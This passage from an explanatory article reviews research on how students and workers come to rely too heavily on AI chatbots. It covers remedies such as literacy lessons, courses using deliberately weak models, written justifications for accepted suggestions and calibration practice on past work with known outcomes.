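
Lessons for students have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. But it cites a 2025 study by Aru's team in which a short lesson didn't reduce students' overreliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

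Letting people see an AI fail may work better than telling them that it can. In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026), students who used deliberately weak language models in a semester-long course ended the course trusting AI output less than a control group did. One student said they had learned that AI "can sound convincing even when it is wrong". The students may have learned to check AI output, or they may have learned to distrust weak models and extended that distrust to much better ones.

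*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review, concludes that AI literacy adjusts people's trust in AI rather than simply raising it. In the research it covers, people with moderate literacy had the best-calibrated trust, while very heavy users could rely on AI too much. If so, more experience with AI won't necessarily correct overreliance.

### What works outside the laboratory

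The remedies with evidence from real classes are having students write down their reasons, giving them tutors that offer hints and, more tentatively, teaching courses in which they see AI fail. Teachers can require all three. Tao and colleagues mention that some instructors in Australia already make students log each AI suggestion they accept and justify it in 50 to 75 words.

Employers could require written reasons too, though three extra minutes for every eight suggestions would soon use up the time that AI saves. It would make more sense to require them only for work where mistakes are expensive, such as figures a client will act on. People may also get used to the requirement and type "looks fine" each time, as some students did within a single session.

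Training that depends on feedback is harder to use in an office, because both the calibration training and Shaw and Nave's rewards and feedback relied on someone knowing the right answers. A company could get some of the benefit by having staff practice on past work whose outcome it knows. For example, the analyst could estimate last year's sales with the chatbot's help, say how sure she was, and then look up the real figures.

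She might need to repeat the exercise. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes university courses that expose students to AI failures. It notes that similar training against misinformation begins to wear off after about 13 days unless people get a reminder.
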